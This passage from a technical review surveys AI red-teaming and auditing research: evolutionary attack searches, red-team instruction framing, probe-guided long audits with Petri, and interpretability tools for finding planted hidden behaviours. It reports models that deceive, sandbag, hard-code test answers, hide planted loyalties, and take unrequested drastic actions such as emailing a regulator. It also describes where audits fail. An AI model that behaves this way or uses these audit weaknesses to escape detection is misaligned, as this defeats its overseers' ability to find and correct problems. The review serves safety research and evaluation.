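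Embeddings can mislead in a similar way. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could be far apart by embedding distance and still fall into only a few categories of harm. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared two measures by using each to sort 3,139 attack prompts into groups. One used embeddings, and the other used a model that predicts whether each of two texts implies the other. With a grouping method that links neighbouring prompts into chains, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off their group's topic with the embedding measure, compared with 80.6% with the other. A chain can join two unrelated prompts if each step is short enough.

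They then used each measure to guide ten searches. Although the 50 best prompts reached the same median score, 0.80, under both measures with that grouping method, the embedding version kept strong prompts on many topics. The other concentrated on a few topics, with many variants of a single request about SQL injection (an attack on databases). The 50 best prompts also became more alike as the search went on, whichever measure and grouping method Shelar and Desell used.

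How an AI agent's state is defined can determine whether a search finds any attacks. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested a search that returns to unusual states of an agent and explores from there. The search found six attacks when a state was defined only by the names of the tools the agent had used, and none with more detailed definitions. A likely reason is that nearly every state is new under a detailed definition, so novelty no longer guides the search, though six attacks are too few to be sure.

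### How instructions frame the search

Before any of these measures applies, someone writes the attacker's instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms. To measure the effect of the instructions, they rewrote five real sets for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and they tried every attack on five targets.

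| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad harm / a narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

More detailed instructions raised success for psychological harm but lowered it for physical harm, a difference hidden by the averages. For psychological harm, success rose from 16.0% to 22.7% when the instructions went from a narrower type to one specific harm. For physical harm, success on GLM-5.2, the largest target, fell from 13.9% with the broad wording to 5.3% when the instructions named a specific harm, such as making ricin. In a statistical model of the results, a typical change in the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target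 model (1.31).

The evidence is strongest for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because Feffer and colleagues varied these deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their apparent effects could be due to something else in those texts. The experiment also measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of failure they revealed. It shows that a low success rate for some harm can reflect the instructions as much as the model.

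### Revising the axes

Researchers don't have to keep the first set of axes. Wang and colleagues added an eleventh style, the plain request with no disguise, to the ten from Rainbow Teaming. Their method improved coverage by 27.63% and the QD-score by 25.97% over earlier ways of training attackers. But they trained the attackers to fill the same grid they used to measure coverage, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new style.

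Other methods let the search develop its own categories. *EvoFlint* (2026) evolves strategies for whole conversations, and after five generations its archive held 39 named strategies. Its success rate averaged 72.1% across four models, compared with 44.0% for the best earlier system. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) also evolves strategies instead of wording, which makes the results easier to read but the search space smaller. Shelar and Desell's groups needed no preset grid, though all their searches started from the same 50 prompts.

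So revised and generated axes can be associated with higher success and better coverage of a chosen grid, but none of these results shows that they uncover kinds of failure a fixed grid would have missed. Testing that would require a measure of variety the search didn't use. Yun and colleagues came closest when they checked prompts against categories of harm as well as embedding distance, and a tester can do the same for any of these methods with little extra work.

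## Steering long audit conversations with the target's activations

Most attacks described so far consist of a single prompt, but some failures appear only after many turns of conversation. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) audited versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on conversations filtered in different ways. One kind of filtering reduced concerning behaviour in 30-turn audits but not in 10-turn audits, possibly because a short conversation rarely puts enough pressure on the model.

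In a long audit, the tester must decide which conversations are worth continuing and what to say next. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen) tests whether the target's activations can help the tester decide.

### An audit as a tree

Petri is a widely used tool for this kind of audit. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation tools. Petri uses three models: an auditor, the target and a judge. The tester writes a short instruction, called a seed, describing a scenario. The auditor then invents the user, writes the target's system prompt, sends messages and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. According to the tool's documentation, *Inspect Petri*, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default, and the judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy.

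Every message the auditor might send starts a different branch of the conversation. With only two possible messages per turn, a 12-turn conversation has 4,096 paths, and exploring them all would take 8,190 replies from the target. Petri's auditor follows one path at a time. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier turn and try a different message. It therefore has to judge from the text whether a branch is worth continuing.

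### Scoring a conversation by where it leads

Jao and Lampinen describe the audit as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. The *state* is the conversation so far, and the *action* is the auditor's next message. The target's partly random reply produces the next state. The *reward* r is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly the target shows the behaviour under audit.

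Choosing branches by reward alone would favour those where the behaviour has already appeared. A search also needs to recognise conversations that are about to produce it, so Jao and Lampinen calculate a *value* for each turn that includes later rewards:

V(t) = r(t) + 0.9 · V(t+1)

The factor of 0.9 makes a reward count for less the further away it is. At the last turn, the value equals the reward, so the calculation starts there and works backwards.

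Suppose the auditor plays a user who believes a radio is sending them secret messages. At turn 1, the user complains of poor sleep, and the target suggests going to bed earlier. At turn 2, the user mentions the radio, and the target sympathises without questioning the belief. At turn 3, the target agrees that the messages are real.

| Turn | Judge's score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
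| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.82 | 0.74 |

Turn 2 looks almost harmless by its own score, but its value is slightly higher than turn 3's because of what it led to.

If a turn has several continuations, the calculation uses either the average or the maximum of their values. Jao and Lampinen tried both. If turn 2 had a second continuation with a value of 0.2, averaging would give turn 2 a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, while taking the maximum would leave it at 0.82.

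### Predicting value from activations

These values are available only after a conversation has ended, and the search needs them while it is still going on. Jao and Lampinen therefore train a probe to predict them. For each turn in a set of finished audits, they take the target's activations at one layer and average them over all the tokens in the auditor's message and the target's reply. This gives one list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

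predicted value = w · h

Training fits the weights w to minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual values. The target model doesn't change. Each behaviour and each model size gets its own probe.

The search then uses the probe to decide which conversations to continue, a method called *beam search*. At each turn, the auditor proposes two messages for each of four conversations, the target answers all eight, and the probe predicts a value for each result. The search keeps the four conversations with the highest predicted values. After 12 turns, the target has written 96 replies. Ranking the conversations adds almost no computation because the probe reads activations that the target already computed while replying.

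The search uses the internal signal only to choose which proposals to keep. The auditor, a language model, generates those proposals based on the conversation and the behaviour it is meant to elicit.

### Where the gain comes from

Jao and Lampinen tested 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, on Google's open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout. They ran each search ten times per behaviour and model, and recorded the *peak score*, the highest score a judge gave at any point in the audit. They compared the probes with random choice, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, and with Petri. They cut off each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. These are the average peak scores:

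| What decides which branches continue | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri's auditor | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe trained on averages | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe trained on maximums | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Keeping four branches at random achieved about two-thirds of the probes' lead over Petri. It beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on each of the others, and scored higher on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviours. Breadth is a more likely cause of this gain than the repeated scoring of neighbouring branches, which Jao and Lampinen also credit, because random choice ignores scores. Beam search also makes the auditor's job easier, since the auditor no longer decides when to roll back, and the experiment can't separate that benefit from breadth.

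Random search here is much less random than fuzzing. The auditor still writes every message with the target's replies in view, and the search only picks at random among the auditor's proposals. The result suggests that, with a good source of proposals, exploring more widely should come before finding a better way to rank them.

Petri also finds more when it explores several branches, although the evidence comes from an experiment that also gave it many more turns. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, raised its limit from 30 turns on one branch to 235 turns across several, typically five to nine. They compared the most concerning branch of each long audit with the single branch of an ordinary one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.13 to 0.28 for Claude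 Opus 4.8 and from 0.25 to 0.37 for GPT-5.5.

Those figures exclude the many branches that strayed from the seed. A judge rated how closely each branch followed its seed, and the average rating fell from at least 0.85 on the first branch to about 0.5 or less from the fourth onwards. Extra branches can therefore test something other than what the tester asked for.

### Activations against a judge

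The probes raised the peak score by another 0.06 to 0.10 over random choice, a statistically significant gain for both kinds of probe on all three models. Training on maximums instead of averages made a clear difference only on the smallest model. With two continuations per turn, the average and the maximum are often close.

Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. It did about as well as the probes, slightly beating one probe on the smallest model and falling slightly behind the same probe on the largest. On the largest model, its gain over random choice (0.04 ± 0.07) could have been due to chance.

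The probes' clearer advantage is that they reduce the number of judge calls. Opus made three forecasts for each of the 96 replies and the search used the middle one, so ranking by probe saves 288 calls per audit. That figure excludes the calls needed to score the training conversations, so a tester who plans only a few audits of a behaviour may not save any. The audit still needs a judge at the end to determine whether the target misbehaved.

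The probe and the judge used the same search procedure. Besides having access to activations, though, the probe had learned from scored audits of the same behaviour, while the judge, Opus, had only a description of the behaviour and a scoring guide. A small predictor trained on the same scores but using text embeddings, like the network Zymet and colleagues used to choose jailbreak tactics, might match the probe without access to activations. Jao and Lampinen didn't test one. Their result shows that activations contain enough information to rank branches well, but the text alone may contain it too.

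### Learning from a smaller model's failures

Training a probe requires conversations in which the target misbehaves, and a well-behaved target produces few. If it shows a behaviour in one audit out of 500, nearly every value in the training data will be close to zero, and the probe will have almost nothing to learn from. The problem is growing, since Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that recent models misbehave less in these audits than earlier ones.

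Jao and Lampinen get around this by using failures from audits of a smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They feed the audit conversations to a larger model as if they were its own, record the larger model's activations, and train a probe to predict the small model's values from them. Only the conversations and the judge's scores carry over. The probe needs new weights because the two models' activations differ in size.

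On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, these probes did as well as probes trained on each model's own audits, with average differences of about 0.01 or less. They also worked on Gemma 4 31B, a next-generation model, where both kinds of probe reached a peak score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. Both beat random choice on 15 of the 18 behaviours.

A developer could therefore have a probe ready before the first audit of a new model. Similarly, Anthropic recommends trying draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they misbehave more readily.

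But none of the larger models in this experiment was especially well behaved. Random choice reached peak scores of about 0.7 on all of them, so auditing those same models would have produced plenty of failures. The method has not been tested on a target that almost never misbehaves, where it would be most useful.

Failures borrowed from another model may also misdirect the search if the new model fails for different reasons. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri's scenarios more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models but fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had come largely from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios no longer triggered. A probe trained on one developer's model might therefore favour conversations that have little effect on the other's. Jao and Lampinen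 transferred probes only within the Gemma family.

### What a probe can get wrong

A probe can learn to recognise something that merely accompanies the behaviour. In earlier experiments, Jao and Lampinen trained probes to tell conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that didn't, using four ways of making the pairs. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%. One probe scored 94% on pairs made in the same way as its training data but averaged 51% on pairs made in the other ways, probably because it had learned to recognise the writing style of the model that wrote the contrasting replies. Another probe had the same problem with length. Training on a balanced mixture of all four kinds of pairs raised the average to 72%.

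The meaning of activations can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to simple questions. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe still worked on general science questions, but it began to classify false answers as true on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A probe trained only on short exchanges could therefore mislead a search in the long conversations it is meant to guide. Value probes are less prone to this problem because their training data come from every stage of an audit.

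Lampinen and colleagues also found that replaying a conversation written by another model shifted a model's activations in much the same way as a conversation it had taken part in. This may partly explain why a small model's audits are usable as training data for a larger one.

The judge is a more basic limit, because the probe learns to predict the judge's scores. If the judge overlooks subtle flattery, the probe will learn to rank subtly flattering branches low, and the search will drop them. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues had three judges score the same Petri audits for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (cheating on a task instead of solving it). Agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across the behaviours, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Jao and Lampinen also measured success with a judge,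 so an error shared by the training scores and the final scores would count as a success.

Slater and colleagues' main experiment suggests that what the auditor reads beforehand can matter more than how a search ranks branches. They gave the auditor a related benchmark's abstract and transcripts of the target attempting that benchmark. For one pair of models, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, and the abstract alone produced most of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rise is about 0.49, several times what the probes added. The two experiments used different models and measures, and the effect didn't appear consistently for the other behaviours. Even so, a tester should probably improve the auditor's briefing before training a probe.

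### One peak score, one named behaviour

Peak score doesn't measure how many different failures a search finds, and none of the comparisons counted them. A search that finds one way to make the target flatter a user can get the same score as a search that finds ten. Beam search may be prone to finding only one, since all four surviving conversations can descend from the same early exchange.

The highest of many scores also tends to be too high, because the judge often happened to overrate the winner. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this effect for realism by asking the target to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best branch of each audit won 26% of the comparisons used to select it but only 18% of fresh ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 4.6% and 1.6%, and an ordinary audit won 2.0%, so the apparent improvement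 was almost all noise. Jao and Lampinen's beam searches each produced 96 replies, so any exaggeration should be similar for the probes, the judge and random choice. It could still distort the comparison with Petri, because they matched Petri on tokens instead of replies.

Every search in the study also looked for a behaviour that someone had already named. The 18 behaviours come from the default list in Bloom, a tool for measuring a behaviour the researcher specifies (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A probe for blackmail ranks conversations by how likely they are to lead to blackmail, so the search may drop a branch that was heading towards some other failure. Looking for unnamed failures would require a different training signal, because a judge can't score a behaviour without a description of it.

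## Looking for hidden behaviour with interpretability tools

An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden behaviour, but doesn't know what it is, can't train a value probe to look for it. Interpretability tools, which translate a model's internals into words or labels, might suggest what to look for. Several research groups have tested this by planting hidden behaviours in models and counting how often an investigator finds them.

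### Planting a behaviour and searching for it

Researchers fine-tune a model to show a chosen behaviour, such as flattering every user, and often train it not to admit the behaviour when asked. They give the model to an investigator, a person or an AI agent, who doesn't know which behaviour was planted. The researchers compare how often the investigator identifies the behaviour with each tool and with ordinary chat alone. Because they know what they planted, they can count misses, which they couldn't do when auditing an ordinary model.

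Four tools come up repeatedly:

- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a label, such as "government regulation".
- The *logit lens* takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to them, which shows the words the model is leaning towards at that point.
- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations.
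- *Steering* adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model is replying, for instance to push it towards honesty. The investigator compares the steered reply with the normal one.

### What AuditBench found

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents about a model that behaves that way. They then trained every model not to confess. One model in each pair got light training, in which it imitated unrevealing replies, and the other got stronger training that also penalised confessions.

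The investigator was a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and configuration, more than 11,000 in all.

Three of the black-box tools were unusual ways of prompting. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. In *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message, and in *text completion*, it continues raw text with no chat format. The agent had a plain version of each tool and a version in which a helper model wrote the prompts. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

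| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, plain | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and how strongly it had been trained against confessing. On document-trained models with light training against confessing, the five tools (two of them forms of steering) raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same light training, success stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

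How far the black-box tools led also depended on how the models were trained. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in models lightly trained on documents, probably because a model trained on documents tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations. On the more strongly trained of these, which were the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

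### Varied prompts against fixed ones

Prompting the target well did better in the table than looking inside it, but the comparison is confounded because the tools also differed in the prompts they used and in whether the agent could influence them. With the three best tools, the helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied scenarios at a time, following a hint if the agent gave one, and ran the target on all of them. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools accepted no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 prompts, so an agent that grew suspicious about a topic couldn't ask for a reading on it.

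The variety seems to matter a lot. Without the helper, the three ways of prompting did no better than ordinary chat, and with it they did roughly 17 to 23 points better. Random branching also accounted for most of the gain in Jao and Lampinen's long audits, and quality-diversity search is a more systematic way to get the same variety. Reading the target's activations can reveal only what it is processing at the time. If a model changes its behaviour only for Anthropic researchers, its activations on a prompt that never mentions Anthropic may show no sign of this. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find that behaviour, but user sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

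A fair test would give the activation oracle the helper's 100 scenarios and compare its readings with the replies to them. None of the 13 configurations does this. Steering comes closest to a clean comparison, because it ran on prompts the agent wrote itself. One form of steering, derived from prompts that draw out confessions, was among the two strongest white-box tools on the easiest models. The other form, which steered towards honesty, made results worse everywhere. AuditBench therefore shows that varied prompts help, but not how much internal readings would add.

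Prompting can also fail to reveal hidden behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits can miss a narrow planted loyalty unless the auditor already knows whom it favours.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

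The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

In other cases the tool distracted the agent with false leads, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they weren't trained for. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries.

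The agent also sometimes had relevant evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. One model had learned to cheat on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming, which is the right area, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries of another model described enthusiasm that grew over the conversation, and the agent mistook it for flattery.

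When the agent did follow up a reading, the effect could be large. With chat alone, it identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. It found the bias in 8 audits with sparse autoencoder features about AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. It found it in 15 with each of two black-box tools that had a helper.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. If so, the AuditBench figures understate what a strong investigator could do with the same readings.

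### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

A model trained not to confess its secret may still reveal it. If an investigator could have got the answer by asking better questions, a white-box tool may get credit for information that was available without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *elicitation confounder* and introduces a benchmark designed to control for it.

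They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as brand, price and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, it might accept new cars under $30,000 and used cars under $10,000. The other scenarios are choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

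A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each decision. Another third learned only to answer yes or no. The rest learned to give a false reason, taken from a second rule that shares no fields with the real one.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten inputs with the model's decisions, and sometimes one tool's output on the same inputs. It writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. Only the tool output differs between methods, so any difference in accuracy must come from the tool or from chance. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over all four rule sizes.

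| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

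Gradient attribution measures how strongly the words in each field affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching refines this method by changing how the calculation passes backwards through the network. Circuit tracing maps the chains of features that lead to an answer.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. The other three tools never added more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes lowered the score by about two points.

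The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so plain gradient attribution has only a slight lead over no tool, while relevance patching has a firmer one. Relevance patching's lead was larger, at about ten points, when the investigator saw three decisions instead of ten.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. After 78 experiments, the agent had improved on relevance patching by only one or two points and hadn't found a new kind of useful signal.

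### How much a tool could add

Pando also comes with a mathematical limit on what any tool can contribute. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always includes X. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

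The quantity I is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. It is given here in nats, and the outcome of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a tool supplies 0.01 nats, a little over 1% of the information in a coin toss. The best predictor can then gain at most √(0.5 × 0.01) = √0.005 ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the examples and explanation already reveal, I is zero and so is the possible gain. The limit isn't informative for large values of I, since at 0.5 nats it already allows a gain of 50 points, the most that anyone could gain on a yes-or-no question.

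The proof applies to the best possible predictor, and a language model reading ten examples falls short of that. Even if I is zero, a tool can therefore help the language model by giving it information it failed to work out from the examples. As a baseline in the same study, Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree. It generates many trees that fit the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. It doesn't look inside the model, yet it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. For models with false explanations, its score was practically the same as the 78.7% for relevance patching. Some of the gain from gradients may therefore come from making up for the language model's imperfect reasoning about the examples.

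### Why gradients helped and other tools didn't

Each tool gives every field a score, explicitly or implicitly. To find out what the scores respond to, Zhong and colleagues took 80 car-buying models and worked out how much of the variation in scores came from each of three sources:

| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
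| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, weighted by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Logit lens scores depend mostly on the field being scored. "Brand" might score highly in every model, because every model processes the brand, whether or not it affects the decision. The gradient methods give an irrelevant field a low score even when the model represents it clearly, because changing the field would barely affect the decision.

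Gradients helped the investigator identify the relevant fields more than they raised its accuracy. On a score that accounts for both missed and wrongly named fields, relevance patching reached 78.4% for models without explanations, compared with 61.6% for no tool. Accuracy rose less because the investigator also needs the exact thresholds. A four-field rule can have 15 thresholds, and ten examples are too few to locate them all.

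Someone choosing what to test next may only need to know which fields matter. If each of ten fields had two values, there would be 1,024 combinations to try, but only eight if the tester knew which three fields mattered. Pando doesn't measure this benefit, because the investigator gets ten random inputs and can't request more.

The benchmark is also much more structured than a real audit, because its inputs come with named fields, unlike a chatbot's failures. Gradient attribution needs a specific output to explain, such as "yes" over "no", so an auditor can't use it to find out which behaviour to worry about in the first place.

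### People against hidden underperformance

Every target model in AuditBench and Pando has a hidden behaviour to find, and AuditBench counts an audit as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong. Neither benchmark penalises a tool that makes ordinary models appear to have hidden behaviours.

An *auditing game* can also test for false alarms. One team prepares a set of models, and another team has to say which of them have the hidden behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such a game at the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The hidden behaviour was *sandbagging*, which means hiding a capability during a test. Two of the five models given to the auditors sandbagged. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits that made them look suspicious.

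With up to 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and using probes, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. In a second round, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

The probes were more promising than the black-box methods. They correctly flagged deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also flagged honest models, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust them. Training a model on one correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

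Human auditors have done better at a different problem, identifying a model's hidden objective. Three of four teams succeeded in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The sandbagging game had only one team and few models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate for any method. It does show that skilled people can reach the wrong verdict even when their evidence includes a correct internal signal, much like the agents in AuditBench.

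### How the planting changes the result

All these results come from models that researchers deliberately altered, usually by training them briefly on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the resulting behaviour easier to find than behaviour that emerged gradually.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained new models on the first set's replies, which is called distillation.

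Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models but only 16.3% on the distilled ones. Success also varied with the method of direct training. The oracles succeeded only 10.8% of the time with the most realistic method, in which the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. A distilled model learns only from ordinary-looking replies, which may be why it has fewer of the traces that narrow training leaves.

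Most of the best results also relied on comparing the altered model with the original, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to read, which makes the failures of the tools in Pando less discouraging. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's models and found that their training had damaged their general conversation and reasoning. They taught fresh copies the same rules by a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the copies that recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it means that Pando's poor result for the logit lens may partly reflect damaged models.

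They also planted biases about a patient's race, sex or age in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent less successful at finding the age bias. Black-box audits worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their step-by-step reasoning, which fits Pando's finding that a truthful explanation is hard to improve on.

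Training an interpretability tool on a particular target can also make it worse at finding what the target hides. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained on the activations of models with a secret word and became unable to find the word, though an ordinary oracle could still recover it. An auditor who adapts a tool to a target should therefore compare its results with those of the unadapted version.

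### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran open models on real user conversations instead of planting behaviour in them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour, then looked for its cause by editing the prompt and sampling new replies.

In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the misleading names were evidently the cause.

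Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which writes a free-form description of an activation. The test had 1,294 claims that an edit would change Gemma's behaviour. Given one true and one false claim, Opus rated the true one as more likely 81.4% of the time without tools and 80.8% to 81.2% with them.

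None of the tools helped on a second target model, and none helped when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini also did clearly worse with two of the tools. GPT-5.5 and Gemini are much stronger investigators than the Haiku agent in AuditBench, so a weak investigator can't be the whole reason that tools fail to help.

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted secret stands out in the activations because it is unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to hide the word "moon", a tool may report "moon" during an unrelated conversation, and the investigator notices. In the code example, both the cause and the mistake are visible in the conversation. A tool can report that the model's activations represent "max" and a range, but the investigator could already see both and needs to know whether one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder stated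 such a link for only 3 of the 479 true claims they checked.

This test is narrower than an audit, because the investigator receives a possible cause and only has to judge it. Interpretability tools might be more useful for suggesting causes, but Karvonen and colleagues also doubt this. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But four cases are very few, and someone had to notice the behaviour before describing it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be useful for scanning many transcripts for anything odd. That is closer to what a search needs, but their experiment didn't test it. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists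 getting clear gains from such tools for investigating agents as an open challenge.

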